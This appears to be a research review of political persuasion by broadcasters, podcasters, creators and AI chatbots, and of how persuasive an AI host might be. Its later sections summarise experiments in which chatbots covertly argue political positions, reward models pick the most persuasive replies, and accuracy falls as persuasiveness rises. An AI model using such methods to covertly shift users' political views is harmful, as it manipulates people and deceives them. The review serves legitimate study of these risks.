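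### Christian talk radio and Joe Rogan

Recent studies have extended this work to talk radio and podcasts. Salem Communications, a Christian radio network, grew from 18 stations in the contiguous United States in 1992 to 34 in 1996, and announced in 1995 that it would combine religious teaching with conservative political talk. *From the Pulpit to the Polls* (McRae, 2025) again used terrain to separate the effect of reception from Salem's choice of where to broadcast. A one-standard-deviation improvement in signal strength raised the Republican presidential vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, mainly in counties with many evangelical Protestants. The gains lasted at least five election cycles. McRae estimates a persuasion rate of about 3%.

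One of McRae's checks casts some doubt on this. He applied the same method to three earlier periods, before the expansion could have affected the vote. In two of them the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but for 1980–84 it was a gain of 0.65 points, almost as large as the main estimate. This could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the places with better reception were already different.

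Joe Rogan is a more useful comparison for a single AI personality. He hosts the leading long-form podcast in the United States and is the main commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which holds mixed martial arts events around the country. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) found that when the UFC comes to an area, local searches for Rogan increase and young men watch or listen to him more. The researchers then used voter records to test whether these events changed the gap between young men and young women in Republican primary voting, relative to the gap among older people.

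Rogan spoke favourably of Bernie Sanders before the 2016 and 2020 elections and of Donald Trump before the 2024 election. After a UFC event, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 percentage points in the Sanders primaries and widened by about 2.5 points in the Trump primaries. Across all elections, there was no detectable effect. The opposite shifts in the two sets of primaries are hard to explain if the fights themselves make young men more conservative. NASCAR races, boxing matches and UFC events held after the vote produced no such pattern.

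The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. In data tracking online viewing and listening, a UFC event raised the share of young men who played any Rogan content on a given day by about half a percentage point, measured over 150 days. That comes to less than one extra day of Rogan per young man. So little extra exposure seems unlikely to have moved the vote by 2.5 points. The tracking data may have missed a lot of listening, or the UFC may have had its own effect in 2024, since Trump is closely associated with it and regularly attends its events. The outcome measured is the share of primary voters who chose the Republican contest, so part of the change could also come from who turned out to vote.

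*Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026) combined two surveys with an analysis of 36,659 podcast episodes from 2024, and concluded that podcasts as a whole seem to explain only a small part of the widening gender gap among young voters. The evidence is correlational, so it cannot settle the matter, but it suggests a way around selective exposure. Men and women often choose podcasts for their masculine or feminine subject matter and then hear political messages they were not looking for. Only 8.5% of the segments in Rogan's transcripts had a political slant, compared with a third to two thirds on cable news. An AI host that mostly discussed sport or video games could likewise reach people who would never choose a political programme.

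### How the estimates compare

Short political advertisements provide a benchmark. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 randomised experiments on advertisements during the 2016 American presidential campaign. On average, seeing an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. The effects were small regardless of the message, the sender or the viewer. *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) reports that Coppock nevertheless said such small effects could decide a close election.

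| Broadcaster | Change in votes, attitudes or behaviour | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News in 2000 (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | Republican vote share up 0.4–0.7 points in towns with the channel | 3–8% of all viewers, or 11–28% of those who watched for at least half an hour |
| Fox News, 2.5 extra minutes a week (Martin and Yurukoglu) | Republican vote share up 0.3 points among those induced to watch | – |
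| Father Coughlin in 1936 (Wang) | Roosevelt's vote share down about 2 points per standard deviation of exposure | About 28% |
| Salem radio, 1992–96 (McRae) | Republican vote share up about 0.8 points per standard deviation of signal strength | About 3% |
| Joe Rogan (Ash and colleagues) | Young male–female gap in Republican primary voting up 2.5 points (Trump) or down 1.5 (Sanders) | – |
| RTLM in 1994 (Yanagizawa-Drott) | About 10% of the violence | – |
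| One political advertisement (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) | Candidate's rating changed by 0.05 on a five-point scale | – |

These numbers should not be used to rank the broadcasters. A standard deviation of exposure to Coughlin is not the same amount of radio as a standard deviation of Salem's signal. Even comparing persuasion rates can be misleading. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a rate of about 8% for a single 30-second advertisement in laboratory experiments, which is as high as the top of their lower range for Fox News. But the laboratory participants stated their voting intentions soon after seeing the advertisement, whereas the Fox News estimate is based on real votes that people may have cast days or months after watching.

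The table also overstates how persuasive hosts are in general. Researchers study Coughlin, RTLM, Fox News and Rogan because they had unusually large audiences or were involved in unusual events. They rarely study talk shows that close within months and have few listeners. Even a national channel with a clear slant may have no measurable effect on the vote, as the near-zero estimate for MSNBC suggests.

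### Which advantages an AI host would share

A successful host gets much more of a person's time than an advertiser does. In a month, the paid viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment watched about 25 hours of CNN, the length of 3,000 thirty-second advertisements. Their opinions did not move 3,000 times as far, but the extra hours let a broadcaster supply many facts and return to the same subject from different angles. An AI host would not get that much listening just by being on air around the clock. In the tracking data that Ash and colleagues used, young adults who played any of Rogan's content averaged only 2.2 hours of it in total, even though he was the most popular political or news creator in their age group.

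A host who pushes a cause can also lose listeners. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that Fox News would have drawn its largest audience with a much more centrist slant. The operator of an AI host would also have to choose between reaching more people and trying harder to persuade them, unless the political content was rare enough for listeners to tolerate.

An AI host would be well suited to selecting facts. It could leave out every story that hurt one party without saying anything false, and its operator would not need journalists to cooperate. Human hosts sometimes resist. McRae describes how Salem's executives pressed presenters to portray Trump more favourably, and how the company fired one in the middle of a broadcast after he had criticised Trump. The owner of an AI host could try to get the same result by rewriting its instructions, and could do so for a hundred hosts at once.

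Leaving out facts works best when the audience does not hear them elsewhere. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels, and German radio carried no legal opposition to Nazi propaganda. A new AI host would therefore have a better chance of persuading people in a town that has lost its newspaper, or in a language with few broadcasters. Ownership also matters. Martin and Yurukoglu found that the cable news channels could influence elections substantially more if a single owner controlled them.

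Hosts have also done best with audiences who already shared their faith, outlook or prejudices. Coughlin had most influence among Catholics, Salem in evangelical counties and Nazi radio in places with a history of antisemitism. But Fox News had a smaller effect in Republican districts, perhaps because fewer people there were left to persuade. A new AI host would have no church or movement behind it and no record of being right. It could adopt the style and concerns of a particular community, but it would have to earn that community's trust or take over a show that people already trusted.

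The most destructive broadcasters had governments or armed groups on their side. Rwandans who heard RTLM had reason to believe that people who joined the killing would go unpunished, and Germans in March 1933 were listening to a party that already controlled the police. A private AI host in a peaceful country would have no such backing, so these cases are weak evidence that it could persuade its listeners to commit violence. An AI host run by a ruling party or militia would have that backing from the start.

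## What bonds with media figures add to persuasion

People can become attached to a host they have never met, and this attachment seems to help the host keep an audience. There is much less evidence that it makes the host's arguments more convincing. Listeners who feel close to a host tend to agree with that host, but this could largely be because people warm to hosts who share their views.

### Parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships

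The social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" in 1956 to explain how people develop one-sided emotional relationships with radio and television personalities. Researchers have since distinguished the experience of a single programme from the bond that outlasts it. A commuter who feels that a radio host is speaking directly to her is having a parasocial interaction. If she wonders that evening whether the host's sore throat is better, she has a parasocial relationship, a lasting sense of knowing someone who does not know her.

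Researchers published more studies on bonds with media figures between 2016 and 2020 than in the previous 60 years, according to *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* by Schramm, Liebers and colleagues. But most of the earlier work covered film and television, and hardly any covered audio, so it is less certain how well the findings apply to radio hosts.

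The most common measure of these relationships is the Parasocial Interaction Scale, a questionnaire that Rubin and colleagues published in 1985, according to *The Role of Parasocial Relationships in Digital Learning*. Other studies ask people to rate how connected they feel to someone on a scale from 1 to 5. *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) found that parasocial interaction and parasocial relationships are only moderately correlated, so using an interaction scale to measure relationships may blur the two.

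In theory, a bond could make a host more persuasive in several ways. A listener who trusts the host may accept a figure for the cost of the road toll without checking it. She may also argue back less, as people do when a friend makes a weak argument. If she identifies with the host, she may begin to see the toll from the host's point of view. And she may come back every day, and so hear far more about the toll than she would from a host she felt nothing for. The first three effects would make each programme more persuasive. Habit would only increase the number of programmes she hears, although this could still add up to a large effect.

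### Why attached listeners agree with the host

Tukachinsky and colleagues combined 120 studies from four decades and found that parasocial relationships are strongly correlated with persuasive outcomes. They found no significant link between these relationships and a lack of ordinary social ties, so a host would not need a lonely audience. In politics, voters' parasocial bonds with candidates predict support about as well as party loyalty or agreement on the issues, according to the research that Sui (2026) reviews in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?*

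These correlations could arise even if hosts persuaded nobody. Suppose an anti-toll host has 200 new listeners, 100 who already oppose the toll and 100 who support it. People tend to like those who resemble them, so 60 of the opponents become attached to the host but only 20 of the supporters do. A survey would then find that 75% of the attached listeners (60 of 80) oppose the toll, compared with 33% of the others (40 of 120), even though nobody changed their mind.

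This worry is realistic because Tukachinsky and colleagues also found a strong correlation between parasocial relationships and homophily, the sense of being similar to someone. Listening time could also explain part of the pattern. Attached listeners presumably hear more programmes, so they may agree with the host more just because they have heard more of the host's arguments.

In *Political Social Media Influencers and the Parasocial Bridge to Democratically Corrosive Attitudes*, Labarre and Pipal (2026) tried to separate attachment to political influencers from exposure to them in a survey of 1,055 American voters. People who saw more of the influencers' content were more likely to hold populist and conspiratorial attitudes, but no more likely to tolerate political violence or feel that others looked down on them. People who felt attached to the influencers were more likely to think conspiratorially,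 tolerate political violence and feel looked down on.

Attachment and exposure had different correlates, which suggests that attachment matters separately and isn't only a sign of heavy exposure. But this doesn't show that attachment causes anything. People who feel devalued may look for an influencer who takes their side and then become attached. The link between attachment and tolerance of violence was stronger among Trump voters and among people whose media mostly shared their politics, which would fit either explanation.

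Attachment does not always come with a change in behaviour. Viewers who formed emotional bonds with contestants on the weight-loss show *The Biggest Loser* did not become significantly more confident about exercising, and did not significantly change their exercise habits, according to Lubag (2024), in *Can parasocial relationships with reality TV stars impact health and lifestyle behaviors?*

### Paying people to follow creators

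Political campaigns evidently expect such bonds to be useful. In August 2026, *The New York Times* found that campaigns had quietly paid several creators to speak in favour of a candidate (cited in The State Press, *Growing up on the internet*, 2026).

Testing this by changing what creators say to their established followers would be difficult, because few creators would alter the content their income depends on and researchers would struggle to find and recruit those followers. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five creators they did not already follow on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, from August to December 2024.

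The researchers asked some participants to follow left-leaning creators who mostly discussed politics. They asked others to follow creators who usually posted about subjects such as food, fashion or history but occasionally made a video with a liberal policy message. They asked a third group to follow creators whose videos were almost entirely non-political. They also sent some people similar policy messages by text and email every two weeks, without asking them to follow anyone.

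The main results are for participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators, because people without this incentive watched much less. The table gives the change in their overall political position, in standard deviations, compared with people who received nothing. Positive numbers mean a more liberal position.

| What people received | Political share of videos | Just before the election | January 2025 |
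|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly political creators | 77% | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Mostly apolitical creators | 20% | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Non-political creators | 10% | −0.071 | −0.008 |
| Texts and emails | – | 0.032 | 0.015 |

These are marginal effects. Just before the election, people who followed the mostly political creators rated the Democratic Party 3.3 points higher out of 100 than those who followed non-political creators. Compared with people who received nothing, the difference was only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the 3.3-point gap came from the non-political group moving to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this group moved because its members spent more time on social media when conservative content was doing well.

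The effects on behaviour were mixed. Following either kind of progressive creator increased donations to liberal over conservative causes by around 10 percentage points. The mostly political creators also raised reported votes for Kamala Harris by six points compared with the non-political group. The researchers treat the Harris result with caution because there was no similar effect on votes for Congress. Neither kind of creator increased turnout.

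Participants formed some attachment to their creators, feeling very or extremely connected to about a quarter of them. In the month after the quizzes ended, they also kept watching several of the creators' videos a week on YouTube, whereas most of the Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla had paid to watch CNN did not keep watching it. This is fairly good evidence that people will keep returning to a personality they have come to like.

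It is less clear whether the attachment made the videos more persuasive. Chmel and colleagues argue that it did, because the mostly apolitical creators changed policy views about as much as the political ones did, but with far fewer political videos. By January, followers also rated the mostly apolitical creators 0.29 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale. The effects were larger among people who trusted their creators more and felt more connected to them.

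But participants gave these ratings after months of watching, and some may have trusted a creator because they had come to agree with what the creator said. To address this, the researchers predicted each person's ratings from information collected before the experiment, and got similar but less precise results. Still, people likely to warm to progressive creators may be easier to move to the left for other reasons. The first few political videos someone watches may also have more effect than later ones, which would make the mostly apolitical creators look more persuasive per video even if trust made no difference.

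The effect of the texts and emails is particularly hard to explain by trust. They had no personality behind them, yet before the election they moved people almost as far as the mostly apolitical creators did. By January the creators' effect was larger by 0.065 standard deviations, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Chmel and colleagues suggest that their results may understate creators' influence on people who follow them by choice and presumably feel closer to them. This is plausible, but these followers are also more likely to agree with a creator already, which leaves fewer of them to persuade. The researchers also cite a month-long field experiment among college students that found no change in attitudes.

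A friendly manner may not be enough to create a bond. Sui ran two experiments with AI-generated videos of political candidates that varied the visual style and script but kept the face, voice and message the same. Neither an informal, influencer-like look nor a more personal script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent.

Voters probably expect more formality from a future legislator than from a podcast host, so an informal style might harm an AI entertainer's credibility less than a candidate's, though it might harm an AI newsreader's just as much. Bonds take time to develop, and viewers could have come to like the informal style later. But Sui also analysed 16,572 Instagram videos from state legislative candidates and found that the informal visuals they commonly used predicted more engagement. An operator who judged an AI host by its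 likes could therefore choose a style that makes it less credible.

### Attachment to artificial figures

Virtual influencers are digitally created characters with their own social media accounts, though people may write all of the posts. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) compared 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers, including Lil Miquela, and three human ones with similar subjects and numbers of subscribers. About 18% of the comments on the virtual influencers discussed their artificial identity, compared with 0.5% for the humans. Most comments on the virtual influencers were positive (67%, against 77% for the humans), but negative comments were nearly twice as common as for the humans (12.5% against 6.7%).

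This suggests that knowing a figure is artificial makes some people more critical but does not put most people off. The evidence is weak because commenters are not typical of the audience and the paired influencers may differ in other ways.

Marketing researchers have mostly asked whether bonds with influencers make people more likely to buy products. *Sequential mediation of parasocial relationships for purchase intention* (2023), for example, models how a follower's relationship with an influencer affects the intention to buy. Someone who buys a lipstick on an influencer's advice usually has no political loyalty to overcome, so results like these may be weak evidence of how such bonds affect political attitudes.

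Companion chatbots provide better evidence on whether people become attached to something they know is artificial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that a third of a representative sample of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They then had 2,028 people talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

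They controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Adding the vector produced a warm AI that joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, while subtracting it produced a cold, formal one.

Participants who talked to the warm versions felt 10 points more understood on a scale of 0 to 100, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the study, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to the AI even though it took extra time. Goodbye rates were similar overall for the warm and cold versions, so warmth alone does not explain this choice.

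A rough comparison suggests that these bonds are about as strong as those with newly followed human creators. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, participants' average sense of connection just before the election works out to about 41 to 46 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the AI experiment, average scores for sadness at parting, feeling understood and reliance were between 42 and 50. But the two studies asked different questions, and a private conversation is more intimate than a video feed.

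These bonds can also form quickly. Participants' sense of whether the AI was more like a friend or a tool had settled after a week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a study of the companion app Replika, cites earlier research that also suggests that relationships with chatbots form after about a week of regular use.

Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and people liked the warmest version less. As the novelty faded, the warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and this pattern was somewhat more common with the warm versions. Some listeners might therefore keep tuning in to an AI host out of habit after they no longer enjoy the show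 much.

Kirk and colleagues also found that after a month with a warm version, participants agreed more that AI is really conscious and has feelings, by about 5 points out of 100. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no detectable effect a month later. Repeated contact with a friendly AI may therefore change what people believe about AI in general. But the warm versions behaved as though they had feelings, so participants were seeing apparent evidence for that belief. The finding does not show that a warm host could change listeners' minds about a road toll just by being likeable.

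### When the host can answer back

A television presenter will not reply to a viewer who talks to the screen. AI agents can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts it, so a bond with an AI host need not be one-sided. A human host with 10,000 listeners would need more than 800 hours to talk to each of them for five minutes, while an AI host could hold all of those conversations in one evening.

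There are good reasons to think this would make a host more persuasive. Human creators already answer comments and hold question-and-answer sessions, which strengthen followers' sense of a real relationship. *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming* (2021) concludes that hosts can adapt their content to encourage these bonds.

An AI host would also learn from private conversations what each listener cares about. One listener might worry about the cost of driving to hospital appointments and another about traffic outside a school, and the host could address each concern separately. People seem willing to share this information. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 and was high even with the cold versions.

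However, remembering each listener may add less than expected. Kirk and colleagues gave some versions of the AI access to participants' earlier conversations. Participants noticed, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the versions without access. But this had little or no effect on most measures of liking and attachment. Participants also found warm versions more personalised than cold ones, even without access to earlier conversations. Much of the bond may therefore come from general friendliness, which a host can also convey in an ordinary broadcast.

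The experiment by Velez and colleagues is more direct evidence on whether familiarity makes an AI persuasive. Participants used a chatbot for four weeks before it began covertly arguing about basic income. The researchers asked those who already used another AI to bring a summary of their preferences, so that the new chatbot would have this information from the start. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly over those four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

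Eight weeks of covert persuasion then moved people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and those who did not by 0.021. The difference could easily be due to chance, and even the larger figure is marginal. The single open conversation had a much larger effect (0.36), although participants had no reason to feel attached to the survey chatbot.

The open conversation also contained much more argument, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity. The survey chatbot wrote a median of 212 words about basic income, while the covert one wrote 54 in each conversation where it raised the subject. A familiar host who argued openly and at length might be more persuasive than either. Still, the results show that an AI can be persuasive without a bond, and that a few weeks of familiarity do not make brief, covert hints very effective.

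Persuasion can also damage the bond. People in the covert group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. Their overall trust in it did not fall, but they became slightly less willing to recommend it to a friend. Human influencers seem to face a similar problem. Chmel and colleagues cite research which found that loyal followers disengaged from influencers who suddenly became political after the outbreak of the Israel–Hamas conflict. An AI host would run this risk in every private conversation, because one listener who recognised a clumsy attempt at persuasion could post it for the others to see.

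## Experiments in which AI argues with people one to one

AI can change people's minds without having a bond with them, and in typed conversations it has recently become better at this than expert humans. Hackenburg and colleagues recount in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang found AI systems no more persuasive on average than human communicators, and that an early AI debating system could not match professional debaters. In their own four experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, newer models competed with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers across 18,978 conversations.

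### How AI compares with expert persuaders

The first three experiments were about British policy proposals, and participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. The table shows how far each human group shifted participants' views and how much further the AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
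| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue about, and the top performer in each expert group won £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

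The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. In estimates for each individual persuader, the best human reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

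In 71% of their conversations, the humans said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. The AI's lead was slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among the better informed), so an AI host might have its greatest advantage over a human host with listeners who are new to a subject.

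### Claim density and the slowed-down AI

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI was winning because it could write so much so quickly. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. So in the second experiment, they made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages as short as the debaters'.

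Models tend to miss a word limit, so the researchers reset it every day:

limit = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations that the researchers have collected. Suppose the debaters average 50 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment. Its limit for the second half is (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words, which brings its overall average back to 50.

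When the AI responded at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). It still moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as the best human group.

The AI seems to have been less persuasive when it slowed down mainly because it gave people less information. Its claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it made in a conversation, fell from about 37 to 12. In an argument over a road toll, "the toll would cost a daily commuter £600 a year" is such a claim, but "the toll is unfair" is not. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt fell by only 6 to 7 points.

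Claim density also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of humans and AI models. Adjusting for it left a gap of about 1 point between AI and humans, which could easily be due to chance.

This explanation is probably mostly right, but the evidence has gaps. The slowed-down AI differed in speed, length and information at once, so the test cannot separate their effects, and 13 group averages are a small sample. Still, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, including among human persuaders.

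More claims also seem to bring diminishing returns. The AI's first dozen claims, together with everything else in its short messages, had an effect of nearly 10 points. Tripling the number of claims added only about 4 more.

Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If either of the last two explanations is right, a host could use the same long list to persuade thousands of people at once. But a radio presenter can make claims only as fast as they can be spoken, and so would lose much of the advantage that the AI had in text.

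### Training, prompts, size and personalisation

In a larger set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes one model more persuasive than another. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, they had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. (The abstract of the final version in *Science* also gives 76,977 participants, but an online summary gives 42,357.) The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were considerably more persuasive than a written message by the same model.

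| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A reward model that selects replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

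The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, the stage at which a developer adjusts how a finished model behaves. OpenAI's changes between August 2024 and March 2025 therefore increased the model's persuasive power by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training of their own. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no clear gain. The other method used a reward model, a separate system that scores possible replies, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least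 as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive AI without a leading company's help and outside that company's safeguards.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts and found that the instruction to supply facts worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts based on moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences) did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

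However, the fact-based prompt does not help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same prompt with American participants and found no overall benefit. The prompt lowered the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 points, measured as the share of people who took the AI's side, while the effects of other models changed little. The amount of information an AI supplies may matter less for some models or settings, or GPT-4.1 may have presented its facts badly.

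Newer models may also supply more facts even when their instructions stay the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 12,681 claims in 6,324 chatbot messages, or 2.0 per message, almost three times the average in the *Levers* experiments. The researchers think the newer model is the most obvious explanation, although they did not compare models directly.

Personalisation had little effect. The researchers gave some models the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An AI host would probably benefit less from what it learned about its listeners in private conversations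 than from having more facts about the toll.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. These immediate effects are substantial, but there is little sign so far that newer models are vastly more persuasive. The models in the debater experiments, some released about a year later, moved people by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o in the *Levers* experiments. This comparison is rough because the prompts and issues differed.

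### Accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Professional fact-checkers who rated a sample of the claims largely agreed with it. When the newer GPT-4o was told to supply facts, the share of its claims rated more accurate than not fell from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the older one. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

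This does not mean that falsehoods are more persuasive than facts. When the researchers told one version of Llama to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model that produces many facts runs out of good ones and starts to include doubtful ones.

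The debater experiments support this view. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

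An honest AI host with plenty of facts could therefore be about as persuasive as a careless one. But audiences would be unlikely to punish the careless one, so a host's accuracy would depend on the people who build and run it.

### Election candidates and campaign advertisements

People had probably not thought much about many of the policies in these experiments. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues instead tested whether AI could change how people felt about well-known politicians. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale of 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of them. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

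*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an average shift of 2 to 3 points. *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but considerably bigger than he would expect from campaign advertising.

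The researchers found larger effects in similar experiments before the 2025 elections, with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. Opposition supporters there moved by up to 10 points. The largest shifts were among 500 people in Massachusetts who talked to an AI about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One of the paper's reviewers put these shifts at roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group, but some groups were small, and one analysis covered only 99 strong opponents of the measure.

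This pattern suggests that AI has less influence once people know a subject well and have taken a side. By the autumn of 2024, most American voters had a firm opinion of Trump, but far fewer probably had one about psychedelics. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because the countries differed in many other ways.

Reviewers of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* raised further doubts in their published reports. A committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and one reviewer asked how many people had switched sides. Another objected that the researchers had tested dozens of outcomes without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The study found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success among 27 strategies. But Nai and Vargiu, who reviewed the paper before writing about it, pointed out that the AI had been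 told to be polite and fact-based, so it is not surprising that the successful conversations had these qualities.

In all three countries, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-wing candidates, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest this reflects imbalances in what the models "know". An AI host could have the same weakness without its operator intending it.

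Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign advertising. In the first of two experiments, with 12,988 Americans, some people watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four AI models. The video increased the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and the AI by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the AI increased support by 13.6 points and an advertisement by about 6. The advertisement figure is less certain because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate from an earlier study.

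Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least, but even Grok was more persuasive than the advertisements. An earlier study by the same group found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

The comparison favours the AI in length. The median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and seven exchanges, while a human can say perhaps 150 words in a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than a short advertisement, which matters to campaigns deciding how to spend their money. It does not show that the AI was more persuasive per word, or that it would do better than a human with an hour on the radio.

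### Signatures and donations

Real actions are a harder test of persuasion than ratings on a scale. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address and agree to hear from the organisation. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are as large as those of many other tested methods, including face-to-face canvassing, although the studies vary a lot.

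The AI was less successful when the action took more effort. In the first experiment, participants could raise extra money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI got them to click only 2.3 more times on average, and this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

Supplying facts about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies produced 23.7. How much people said they had learned was closely related to changes in their attitudes (r = 0.87 across the versions in the first experiment) but not to signing (r = −0.15).

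The extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, so an AI host whose listeners already agreed with it could still get many of them to sign something.

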